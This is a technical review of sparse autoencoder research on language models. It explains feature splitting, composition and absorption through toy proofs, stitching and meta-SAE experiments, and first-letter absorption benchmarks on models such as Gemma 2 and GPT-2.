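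Minimising description length does not prevent this kind of composition. Suppose every input contains one of three colours and one of three shapes, chosen independently and with equal probability. The six separate latents take $6H(1/3)$, or about 5.5 bits, while the nine combined latents take $9H(1/9)$, or about 4.5. The combined code is shorter even though colour and shape are independent, because the three colours exclude one another and encoding them separately wastes bits. The rule for two yes/no features therefore does not apply to features that come as sets of alternatives.

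In practice, description length can still identify a sensible intermediate width. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared ones that had the same reconstruction error. Wide SAEs with few active latents learned latents that resembled whole digits, and narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments. An SAE between these two extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

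### How many latents in a wider SAE are new

Some added latents do not come from splitting. To distinguish new latents from reworked versions of old ones, Leask and colleagues developed stitching, a method that moves latents from one SAE into another. They applied it to eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small.

The method adds a single latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. The error falls if the latent carries new information, and rises if the smaller SAE already represents that information, because it is then counted twice. Testing every possible combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classify them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. A latent is novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with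 every decoder direction in the smaller SAE. Otherwise it is a reconstruction latent, which is either nearly identical to a latent in the smaller SAE or a reworking of one or more of them.

One novel latent in the SAE with 1,536 latents fires on "make sure". The closest directions in the 768-latent SAE have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher when this latent is active than when it is inactive, while the larger SAE's error is 0.29 higher.

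*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post by the same two lead authors, Bussmann and Leask, put the share of novel latents at about 35%. The share is higher in the pair of SAEs for which they give exact counts, where 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents (43%) are novel. The table shows what happened when they added each latent individually to the 768-latent SAE.

| | Error fell | Error rose |
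|---|---|---|
| Novel latents | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction latents | 281 | 598 |

The rule works well for novel latents, 96% of which lowered the error. It is less reliable for reconstruction latents, almost a third of which also lowered it. The right threshold depends on the model. Leask and colleagues used 0.4 instead of 0.7 for two SAEs from Gemma Scope. Two GPT-2 SAEs of the same size matched on only 94% of their latents, so some latents count as novel even when the width doesn't increase.

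The novel latents' share of the larger SAE understates how much of the added width went to new information. The smaller SAE had 768 latents, and the larger one has 879 reconstruction latents, including near-copies of old latents. Reconstruction latents therefore account for only 111 of the 768 additional latents, and the other 657 are novel. The proportion may be different in wider SAEs, because this was a doubling from a very small dictionary, with only as many latents as GPT-2 small's activations have dimensions.

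Adding all 657 novel latents lowered the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. The full 1,536-latent SAE's error is about 18% lower than the smaller SAE's, so the novel latents alone account for roughly half of the improvement. Adding them also raises L0, because more latents fire on each input.

Reconstruction latents have the opposite effect on L0. Leask and colleagues grouped them with the old latents they resemble and swapped each group as a whole. Most swaps slightly raised the error when made alone, but nearly all lowered L0. The reconstruction latents mostly represent the same information with fewer active latents, as the composition account predicts. Some resembled several old latents, which suggests that they combine those latents.

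Bussmann and Leask built an SAE from novel latents collected across many widths, retraining only the decoder. With about 40,000 latents, it had a lower error than an ordinary SAE with 98,304, but the comparison is unfair because its L0 was much higher. A smaller version with 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar width.

### Breaking latents into parts

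Leask and colleagues tested for composition more directly with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations. If a wide SAE's latents are combinations, a smaller dictionary should rebuild their directions from a few parts. They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE, and it used an average of four meta-latents for each direction.

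Many of the resulting parts make sense. The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system breaks down into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

To check whether such examples were typical, Leask and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of the latents and of their parts. They then gave it the descriptions of one latent's parts and asked which of five latents the parts belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

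The parts also resembled latents from small SAEs trained on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each part's direction with that of the most similar latent from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's accuracy fell only slightly. A wide SAE's latents can thus be approximated by sums of a narrow SAE's latents, a relationship Till had proposed checking.

This is good evidence that many latents in wide SAEs can be divided further, but it does not rule out merging. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest may include something specific to Einstein. The merging account also predicts some resemblance to small SAEs, because a small SAE's latent would be roughly an average of the features it merges. Merging is a weaker explanation for a latent whose parts are as unrelated as Germany and the letter E, but the model could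 still have a real Einstein feature whose latent has also absorbed the directions of more general features.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width is likely to give a complete list of indivisible features, because small SAEs miss information and large ones contain latents that combine several features. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that best suits the task.

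### Detecting a split with a sparse probe

Chanin and colleagues detect splits without comparing SAEs of different widths. They take a concept with known labels, such as "starts with L", and train *k*-sparse probes on an SAE's latents, increasing *k*, the number of latents a probe can use, one at a time. An additional latent improves the probe noticeably if the concept has split across several latents, but adds almost nothing if one latent already captures it. They count a split whenever an added latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, a threshold they chose after seeing that clear splits raised it by 0.05 to 0.1.

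In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents on the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, the score for L rose sharply when the probe used two latents instead of one. One of the latents fires on tokens that start with a lowercase l and the other on tokens that start with a capital L. The score for N barely changed, so the test detected no split for N.

Splitting a latent for words starting with L into one for lowercase and one for capital L does little harm. Each new latent follows a simple rule, both are easy to find, and they can be used together to detect every word starting with L. For some purposes, the two separate latents are more useful than one. Absorption is more troublesome because the general latent fails to activate on some words that fit its apparent meaning.

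The test shows that several latents share a concept, but not why. The capital L latent could match a real feature of the model, or it could combine "starts with L" and "starts with a capital letter".

### Whether splitting ever stops

If the merging account is right, splitting should stop once an SAE has a latent for every real feature. The training loss gives less reason to expect this, because latents for more specific combinations can keep lowering L0, and tiling a curved feature could also take up many new latents. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter.

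Bereska and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of a small network with 64 neurons, using a task that limits how many meaningful features there can be. The network solved three parity problems, each of which required it to determine whether four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The SAEs had 32 to 1,024 latents and were trained with L1 penalties from 0.01 to 10.

They did not count latents directly. If $p_i$ is latent *i*'s share of the total activation over all inputs, their number of effective features is

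$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Bereska and colleagues measured the effective number of latents, *F*, in SAEs of increasing width. A hundred equally active latents give *F* = 100, and rarely active latents add little. With sparsity penalties of 0.1 or more, *F* levelled off as the dictionary grew, although the strongest penalty, 10, suppressed the features altogether. With a penalty of 0.01, *F* kept rising at every width they tried. They attribute this rise to splitting, in which the SAE divides single features into spurious finer parts.

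The result shows that the count need not grow forever, but *F* can stay nearly flat even while some latents split. If one of a hundred equally active latents divides into two equal halves, *F* rises only from 100 to 100.7. The network is also far simpler than a language model, and its task is far simpler than language modeling.

A stronger penalty may also fail to stop composition, because the saving from each combined latent grows with the penalty. Bereska and colleagues' SAEs had little opportunity to compose features because they used the same directions for the encoder and the decoder. In the split code for A and B, the latent for A alone must stay inactive when B is also present, so its encoder direction must respond negatively to B. If the decoder shares that direction, the latent can no longer output A alone. Most SAEs for language models, including the Gemma Scope SAEs, have separate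 encoder and decoder directions. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found more splits per letter at lower L0, where the codes are sparser.

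## Why absorbing a general feature lowers the training loss

The split code for two features A and B normally needs three latents: one for A alone, one for B alone, and one for both together. If B never occurs without A, the latent for B alone is unnecessary, so the split code needs only two latents, the same number as the separate code. An SAE can then lower its L0 without using more of its dictionary. Feature absorption is the split code applied to a pair like this, for example "starts with S" as A and "short" as B.

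### A toy experiment with four features

Chanin and colleagues demonstrated absorption on artificial data. They created four features with orthogonal directions in a 50-dimensional space. Each feature was either absent or present with strength 1, and every input was the sum of the directions of the features present. Feature 0 occurred on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. They then trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on 100 million of these inputs, giving it four latents, one for each feature.

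When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. Each latent fired only when its feature was present, and its decoder direction matched that feature's direction.

Chanin and colleagues then made feature 0 the parent of feature 1. Feature 1 still occurred on 5% of inputs, but now only on inputs that also contained feature 0. The latents for features 2 and 3 remained correct, while the other two changed:

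| | Fires when | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | feature 0 is present without feature 1 | feature 0 |
| Specific latent | feature 1 is present | features 0 and 1 |

The general latent's decoder direction still matches feature 0, so inspecting the decoder doesn't reveal a problem. However, the latent fails to fire on a fifth of the inputs that contain feature 0. Karvonen and colleagues describe such a pair as a latent for A and a latent for "B except A", where A implies B. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the same pattern in a larger toy hierarchy, where an ordinary SAE's parent latent never fired when one of its children did.

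### The cost of each degree of absorption

Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. Let $f_1$ be the direction of the general feature and $f_2$ that of the specific one, both of length 1 and orthogonal to each other. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
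| Specific latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

With δ = 0 each latent represents one feature, and with δ = 1 absorption is complete. The SAE has no biases, so each latent's activation is the dot product of the input with its encoder direction, or zero if that is negative. Three kinds of input are possible:

- **Neither feature.** Both latents are silent and the output is zero.
- **The general feature alone.** The input is $f_1$. The general latent fires at 1 and the specific latent is silent, so the output is $f_1$.
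- **Both features.** The input is $f_1 + f_2$. The general latent fires at 1 − δ and the specific latent at 1, so the output is $(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$.

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, so the reconstruction error does nothing to discourage absorption. The L1 cost, however, depends on δ. If $p_{11}$ is the share of inputs with both features and $p_{10}$ the share with the general feature alone, the expected sum of the activations is

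$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

In the toy experiment $p_{11}$ is 0.05 and $p_{10}$ is 0.20, so complete absorption lowers the cost from 0.30 to 0.25.

This overstates the saving, because the specific latent's decoder direction has a length of $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. If the SAE must keep its decoder directions at length 1, the specific latent has to fire more strongly to make up for it, and the cost becomes

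$$p_{11}\left(1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right) + p_{10}$$

The penalty with complete absorption is then about 0.27, still less than 0.30. It falls steadily from δ = 0 to δ = 1 because the square root grows more slowly than δ. Some SAEs don't fix the length of their decoder directions and instead multiply each activation by its decoder direction's length in the penalty. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the two designs have the same optimal solutions apart from scale, so the reduction is the same for both.

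Absorption lowers L0 from 0.30 to 0.25 only when it is complete (δ = 1), because at any smaller δ the general latent is still active on the overlap, however weakly. In a JumpReLU SAE, L0 drops slightly earlier, once 1 − δ falls below the general latent's threshold. Absorption also lowers the description length that Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed, from 1.10 to 1.01 bits per input in this example.

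The proof compares only solutions within a single family, so a solution outside that family could have an even lower loss. It also does not show that training reaches the minimum, although training did reach it in the toy experiment.

### Whether separate latents are stable

Dorrell's analysis covers a much wider range of solutions. It assumes an L1 penalty, decoder directions of length 1, and the best possible code for each input rather than the code a one-pass encoder would give. Dorrell asks which dictionaries are local optima, meaning that no small change lowers the loss.

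One necessary condition concerns pairs of latents. Take a latent's activation *z*, divide it by its average $\bar z$ and subtract 1. The result is −1 when the latent is silent and rises as it fires more strongly. If θ is the angle between the decoder directions of two latents, the dictionary can be a local optimum only if

$$-\cos\theta \;\in\; \text{the range of } \left(\frac{z}{\bar z} - 1\right) \text{ for either latent while the other is silent}$$

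Separate latents for a parent and its child fail this test. The child latent never fires while the parent latent is inactive, so its range is the single value −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents would need to have the same direction, but in the toy experiment the features are orthogonal and cos θ is 0.

After complete absorption, the same pair passes. Each latent is now active only when the other is inactive, so the range is −1 to 4 for the general latent and −1 to 19 for the specific one. The decoder directions are 45 degrees apart, so −cos θ is about −0.71, which lies within both ranges.

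Under these assumptions, a dictionary in which a parent latent and a child latent fire together is not even a local optimum. Dorrell regards absorption as a kind of splitting, because both replace a hierarchy with mutually exclusive categories. In absorption, one of these categories consists of the cases of the general feature that no specific latent covers.

Dorrell also tested the condition on an SAE with an L1 penalty, trained on one layer of GPT-2 small. None of 14 million pairs of latents violated the condition on the kind of text used for training. Some pairs did on code and on French and German Wikipedia, and most of these were hierarchical. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words fired whenever a grammatical latent for "as" or "like" did. The results agree with the theory, but the test is easy to pass, because a single input on which the child latent fires strongly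 without the parent can widen the range enough for a pair to pass.

Absorption may also happen because training gets stuck. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) treat a parent as a group of narrower concepts, such as "dog" for four breeds. They prove that if an SAE can have one latent for all four breeds, it can also have one for a single breed and another for the remaining three. They also show that such arrangements can be partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower the loss as long as each latent responds to the same features. Training could therefore stop there even when a better solution exists.

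This explanation is less specific than the one based on sparsity. The theorem about partial minima applies to any achievable division of features among latents in which some latent responds to more than one feature, whether or not the features form a hierarchy. The analysis has no sparsity penalty and assumes that features rarely occur together. At a partial minimum, changing the encoder and decoder together might still lower the loss, so better optimisation could free an SAE that is stuck there, but it would not prevent absorption that lowers the loss.

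### Partial absorption

In the first toy experiment, every feature had a fixed strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary around 1, absorption became incomplete. The table shows some of their sample inputs and the resulting activations.

| General feature | Specific feature | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
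| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The specific latent adds nearly the same amount of the general direction every time it fires. Its activation of 1.27 corresponds to 1 unit of the specific direction and about 0.78 of the general one, since $\sqrt{1.27^2 - 1} \approx 0.78$. The general latent adds the rest, which is 0.22 when the general feature has strength 1 and nothing when it has strength 0.75. If the specific latent added more, the reconstruction would overshoot whenever the general feature was weak, and the general latent could not correct this because its activation is never negative.

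The general latent still fires on some inputs that contain both features, but at about a fifth of its normal strength or less. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. A test that detects only strong activations would miss these cases.

Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy. In one experiment, the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. When both were present, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00, so the specific latent had absorbed about a third of the general direction.

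Extending the proof to this case shows why. Let $p_{01}$ be the share of inputs that contain only the specific feature. On these inputs the specific latent wrongly adds $\delta f_1$, which causes a squared error of δ². For small δ, the change in the loss is approximately

$$p_{01}\,\delta^2 \;-\; \lambda\, p_{11}\,\delta$$

where λ is the weight of the L1 penalty. The saving grows in proportion to δ and the error in proportion to δ², so a little absorption always lowers the loss. The best amount is

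$$\delta = \frac{\lambda\, p_{11}}{2\, p_{01}}$$

as long as this is well below 1. A stronger penalty therefore leads to more absorption, and so do rarer exceptions. With 95% co-occurrence, $p_{11}$ is 19 times $p_{01}$. For features 0 and 1 in the first experiment, when they were independent, it was only a third of $p_{01}$, so the formula gives 57 times less absorption at the same penalty. In a strict hierarchy there are no exceptions, and nothing stops δ from rising to 1.

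### Absorption without a sparsity penalty

TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but absorption can still lower their loss by freeing active latents for other features. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with *K* = 2 on 12 orthogonal features. The general feature occurred on 40% of inputs, the specific feature on 60% of those, and each of the other ten on 15% of all inputs. The general and specific latents again showed clear absorption.

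The average input in this experiment contains 0.40 + 0.24 + 10 × 0.15 = 2.14 features, slightly more than the two active latents allowed, so an SAE with separate latents must leave some features out of its reconstruction. Complete absorption saves one latent on 24% of inputs, which lowers the average number needed to 1.90 and gives the SAE enough active latents for all the features.

If *K* is large enough to cover every active feature, separate latents already reconstruct the input perfectly, so absorption brings no gain. If *K* is too small, latents can mix features even without a hierarchy. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves that, for orthogonal features, a TopK dictionary with one latent per feature is not a local minimum of the squared error when *K* is below the true number of active features.

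The reason is similar to that for imperfect co-occurrence. Suppose the latent for A fires on some inputs where B is also present but B's latent is not among the top *K*. Adding a small amount ε of B's direction to A's decoder lowers the error on these inputs in proportion to ε, but raises the error on inputs that contain A without B only in proportion to ε². The BatchTopK experiment therefore does not fully separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of a small *K*.

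The distinction may matter little for language models. Gao and colleagues' scaling law for GPT-4 predicts that reconstruction keeps improving as *K* grows within the range where the law applies. In that range, an SAE can always use an active latent that absorption frees.

### How added width leads to absorption

A specific latent must exist before it can absorb a general feature. If an SAE has no latent for "short", no other latent supplies the S direction on that word, so the "starts with S" latent keeps firing. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a different problem in narrow SAEs, where a latent mixes correlated features because the SAE has too few latents to separate them.

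Templeton and colleagues found that wider SAEs have latents for rarer concepts. As an SAE widens, more words therefore get their own latents, and each new word latent can absorb the directions of the general features that the word implies. The new latents lower the reconstruction error because they represent what is distinctive about each word, and absorption also lowers the sparsity penalty.

Absorption could make a general latent miss most occurrences of its feature. Suppose a language has 1,000 words starting with S, and their frequencies follow Zipf's law. If an SAE had a separate latent for each of the ten most common S words, and each absorbed the S direction completely, the "starts with S" latent would miss 39% of S words in running text. With separate latents for the hundred most common, it would miss 69%. These are upper limits, because a word's latent may not absorb the S direction.

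Without any limit on width, general latents would disappear. Dorrell shows that an SAE with an L1 penalty could then reach the lowest possible loss by firing a single latent on each input, much like the lookup table that Gao and colleagues describe. In the hierarchical toy experiment, the features can form 11 combinations, so an SAE with 11 latents instead of four could give each combination its own latent, and only one would fire at a time.

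### A boundary for families of features

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a formula for when a family of related features collapses into one direction. They call this collapse absorption, as when a dictionary has a latent for "fruit" but none for "apple", "banana" or "pear". Chanin and colleagues use the same word for a different case, in which the specific latents exist but the general latent fails to fire.

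Their model gives every member of a family the same parent direction *v*, plus an individual direction $r_i$ multiplied by α. All these directions have length 1 and are orthogonal, so α measures how much the members differ. When *k* members are present, the input is $kv$ plus α times the sum of their individual directions. Each active latent costs λ, and the SAE can encode the input in two ways:

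- **Child coding.** Each member has its own latent, with the direction $v + \alpha r_i$. The reconstruction is exact and *k* latents fire, so the cost is λ*k*.
- **Parent coding.** One latent with the direction *v* fires at strength *k*. The individual directions are lost, so the cost is α²*k* + λ.

Parent coding is cheaper when λ is above

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

If α² = 0.25 and two members are present, the boundary is 0.5. With four members it is 0.33, and it approaches α² as more members are present. With only one member there is no boundary, because parent coding never gives a lower loss. Child coding is then absorption as Chanin and colleagues define it, since the "apple" latent also supplies the "fruit" direction and no "fruit" latent fires. So the boundary does not predict when a latent such as "starts with S" will miss a word.

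Zhang and colleagues checked the formula on 30 artificial settings with different family sizes and values of α. The penalty at which parent coding began to give the lower loss on at least half the relevant inputs was always within 6% of the prediction. This check only calculates the losses of the same two codes on random inputs, without training an SAE. In a separate test, trained TopK SAEs switched at close to the predicted number of active latents in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with families of 16 members, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the individual directions.

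The evidence from real SAEs is mixed. Zhang and colleagues used public TopK SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small open language model, and took families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. In a preregistered test, they predicted that families with a higher boundary would have fewer members sharing the same most active latent. They required a correlation of −0.6 or lower but found +0.41. They traced this largely to family size, because a single latent is more likely to be the most active one for a large share of a small family by chance.

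Another measure, developed afterwards, compares how well the decoder directions match a family's shared direction with how well they match its members' individual directions. Its correlation with the predicted boundary was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. On new families, the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. Randomly grouped words did not reproduce the result.

These correlations test the formula only weakly, because Zhang and colleagues used family size in place of *k* when they calculated the boundary and then controlled for family size. The remaining correlations mostly reflect the effect of α, so they suggest that the SAEs' directions depend on how much a family's members differ. They do not show that a real SAE switches from child coding to parent coding at λ<sub>c</sub>.

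## How much absorption is found in language models, and how it changes with width

Absorption lowers the training loss in simple artificial settings, but that does not show how often it occurs in SAEs trained on language models. The standard tests use the first letter of a word, which is easy to label.

### The missing S in "short"

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed several words with their first letters and ended with a new word, so that the correct next token was that word's first letter. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word's token and ran SAEs on the same activations.

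In one of these SAEs, on layer 3 with an L0 of 59, the "starts with S" latent (number 6510) does not fire on "short". The probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it, so the information is present. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word such as "SHORT", fires instead.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on the words it detects, so the two add about the same amount of the S direction. A search for latents that resemble the probe would easily miss latent 1085.

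To test whether the model uses this S direction, Chanin and colleagues ablated latents (set them to zero). They measured the effect on the logit (the raw next-token score) of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. They left the SAE's reconstruction error in the activations so that the ablated latent was the only change. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, which divides the odds of S against a typical wrong letter by about 400. Every other latent had an effect well below 0.5.

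Latent 1085 also carries other information about the word "short", so ablating it could have disrupted the answer by removing that information. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the latent and ablated what was left, they found no significant effect. The model was therefore relying on the S direction that latent 1085 supplied.

### From one case to a rate

To find out how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues turned the analysis into a procedure that they could run on any SAE:

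1. **Find the main latents.** A *k*-sparse probe picks out the latent that best detects a letter, along with any others that the letter has split into. Without this step, a latent for capital S would seem to miss every lowercase word.
2. **Collect the misses.** These are the words on which no main latent fires but the probe on the full activations gives the right letter. If a letter has more than 200 misses, a random sample of 200 is enough for an estimate.
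3. **Ablate.** An approximation called integrated gradients estimates how much each active latent contributes to the correct answer.
4. **Apply two thresholds.** A miss counts as absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect exceeds that of the next latent by at least 1.0.
5. **Divide.** The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter.

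Suppose the probe correctly identifies 500 S words, the main latents miss 60 of them, and 40 of those misses pass both thresholds. The absorption rate is then 40/500, or 8%.

Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by hand after looking at examples. They expect similar results from any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05 and any margin between 0.5 and 3, because clear cases are far from both thresholds. Most absorbing latents had a cosine similarity of 0.05 to 0.15.

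The rate is probably an underestimate. It leaves out words for which two or more latents share the absorbed direction, since the strongest may not exceed the others by the required margin. It also leaves out partial absorption, in which the main latent still fires weakly.

The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers (numbered from 0). By about layer 18, the model has copied the first letter from the word's token to the position where it answers, so ablating a latent at the word's token changes nothing, whether or not absorption has occurred.

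The test also counts each word in the model's vocabulary once, however common it is, so the absorption rate can be low even when the problem is serious, if the affected words are common. In the earlier example of 1,000 S words with Zipf frequencies, complete absorption of the ten most common would give a rate of only 1%, but the "starts with S" latent would miss 39% of S words in running text.

### Absorption in public SAEs

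Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, the rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. The rate showed no obvious pattern across layers 0 to 17, but it varied greatly between letters.

Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU SAEs, so Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the first eight layers of two other small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, and TopK SAEs on the Llama model. They found absorption in all of these, so it is not specific to one activation rule or model family.

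Raising L0 reduces absorption but also lowers precision. In Gemma Scope SAEs with a low L0, the best latent for a letter was usually right when it fired (high precision) but missed many words beginning with that letter (low recall). At a high L0, it fired on most of those words but also on many that began with other letters. Absorption is one cause of the low recall, though a latent can also miss words for other reasons.

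The F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. Even at these L0 values, no SAE latent did as well as the linear probe. The best L0 also depended on the letter, with rare letters such as Z doing best at the lowest L0 and others at around 30 to 50.

### Measuring partial and shared absorption

SAEBench, the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, has a version of the test that works at every layer and includes partial and shared absorption. It does not use ablation. Instead, it measures how much of the letter's direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. If $p$ is the probe's direction, $a_i$ the activation of latent *i* and $d_i$ its decoder direction, both directions having length 1, the latent's contribution is

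$$c_i = a_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$$

Let *M* be the total contribution of the main latents and *A* the total of all positive contributions from other latents. The activation vector *x* itself contains $x \cdot p$ of the letter's direction. The score for one word is

$$\text{absorption} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{A}{A+M} & \text{if } M < x \cdot p \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the SAE's mean absorption is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

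For example, suppose the activation contains 10 units of the S direction. The main latents supply 6, and three other latents supply 3, 2 and −1. The score leaves out the −1, so it is 5/(5 + 6), or 45%. Chanin and colleagues' procedure would not count this word, because a main latent fires on it.

The score does not show that the model uses the direction supplied by the other latents, which the ablations were meant to test. It can also count contributions that have little to do with absorption. The full formula can limit which latents count as absorbing, but the published settings exclude almost nothing, so any latent that overlaps slightly with the S direction by chance adds to *A*. If the main latents supply 9.9 of the 10 units and two others supply 3 and −2.9, the score is 23%, even though those two add only 0.1 together. The score would be zero if the main latents supplied 10.1.

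Later work has applied stricter limits. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, count at most three absorbing latents per word, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 with the probe. Together, these latents must supply at least 40% of the letter's direction. They also report full absorption, the share of words on which every main latent is inactive and a single other latent supplies at least 40% of the direction.

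In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) studied how removing some of a model's weights affects SAEs. Their baseline results, from the intact models, cover public SAEs at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, including layers where the ablation test cannot be used.

| Model and layers | Mean absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layers 0–8 | 6.7% | 3.5% |
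| Gemma 2 2B, layers 9–17 | 6.7% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layers 18–25 | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, all layers tested | 10.0% | 6.5% |
| Mistral 7B, three layers | 42.9% | 41.5% |

Full absorption in Gemma 2 2B ranged from 1.3% at layer 6 to 19.3% at layer 24. The late layers showed more absorption than the layers Chanin and colleagues could test. However, Gupte and colleagues do not give the width or L0 of each SAE, so differences in sparsity could explain the rise with depth and the much higher figures for Mistral.

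In Gupte and colleagues' results, mean absorption is lower than full absorption in the late layers. This could not happen under SAEBench's published settings, because a word whose main latents are all inactive would score 100%, making the mean at least as high as the full rate. Their software must therefore have used stricter limits, so their figures are not directly comparable with the scores Karvonen and colleagues published.

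The two scores can also differ widely for the same SAE. In a public SAE for layer 8 of Mistral 7B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 285, Dalili and Mahdavi measured mean absorption of 66.1% but full absorption of only 17.0%. Most of the absorption in this SAE was partial or shared, which a test for silent latents would miss.

### Comparing widths at equal sparsity

Because sparser SAEs absorb more, a comparison of widths is fair only at equal L0. Karvonen and colleagues came close to this with the SAEs they trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each design and width, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, they aimed for the same six L0 values between 20 and 640 and used the same training data in the same order. Averaged over SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200, absorption increased with width in every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. L0 is set directly in TopK SAEs, so a difference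 in sparsity is unlikely to explain the increase in that design.

Unequal training is a possible alternative explanation. All the SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, but under the trend that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4, an SAE with 16 times as many latents needs about six times as many tokens to converge. Karvonen and colleagues followed 16,000-latent SAEs through training and found that many benchmark scores had reached most of their final value after 50 million tokens. This makes undertraining a less likely explanation, but they did not check this at 65,000 latents.

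The trend continues in much wider SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues also tested Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000, 65,000, 131,000 and one million latents, at three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. When they plotted absorption against L0 for each width, wider SAEs showed more absorption in both models. They do not quantify the increase, so it is unclear whether it slows as width approaches one million latents.

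Chanin and colleagues found similar evidence in an editing experiment. They tried to make Gemma 2 2B give a wrong first letter by switching off the main latent for the correct letter and switching on the one for another letter. This worked better in autoencoders with 16,000 latents than in those with 65,000. Even in the layers where it worked best, the edit worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because switching off the "starts with S" latent cannot remove an S direction that a word's own latent supplies.

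Comparing SAEs at equal L0 may understate how much absorption increases with width. The wider SAE has a lower reconstruction error at that L0, so it could match the narrower SAE's error with fewer active latents. On Gemma, SAEs with a lower L0 show more absorption.

Results on GPT-2 small are much less clear. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SAEs of three widths on layer 7 at equal L0, with three training runs for most settings. The table shows full absorption of first letters in the two standard designs they tested.

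| Design | L0 | 12,288 latents | 24,576 latents | 49,152 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 60 | 17.0% | 22.0% | 25.5% |
| TopK | 120 | 14.5% | 22.8% | 17.9% |
| TopK | 240 | 11.1% | 17.8% | 16.0% |
| BatchTopK | 60 | 20.7% | 14.8% | 19.0% |
| BatchTopK | 120 | 28.8% | 21.4% | 16.7% |
| BatchTopK | 240 | 32.6% | 28.1% | 33.6% |

In the TopK SAEs, absorption was higher at the largest width than at the smallest for every L0, but it rose steadily with width only at an L0 of 60. In the BatchTopK SAEs, it fell with width at an L0 of 120 and changed little overall at 60 and 240. Between an L0 of 60 and 240, full absorption fell at every width in the TopK SAEs, as on Gemma, but rose at every width in the BatchTopK SAEs.

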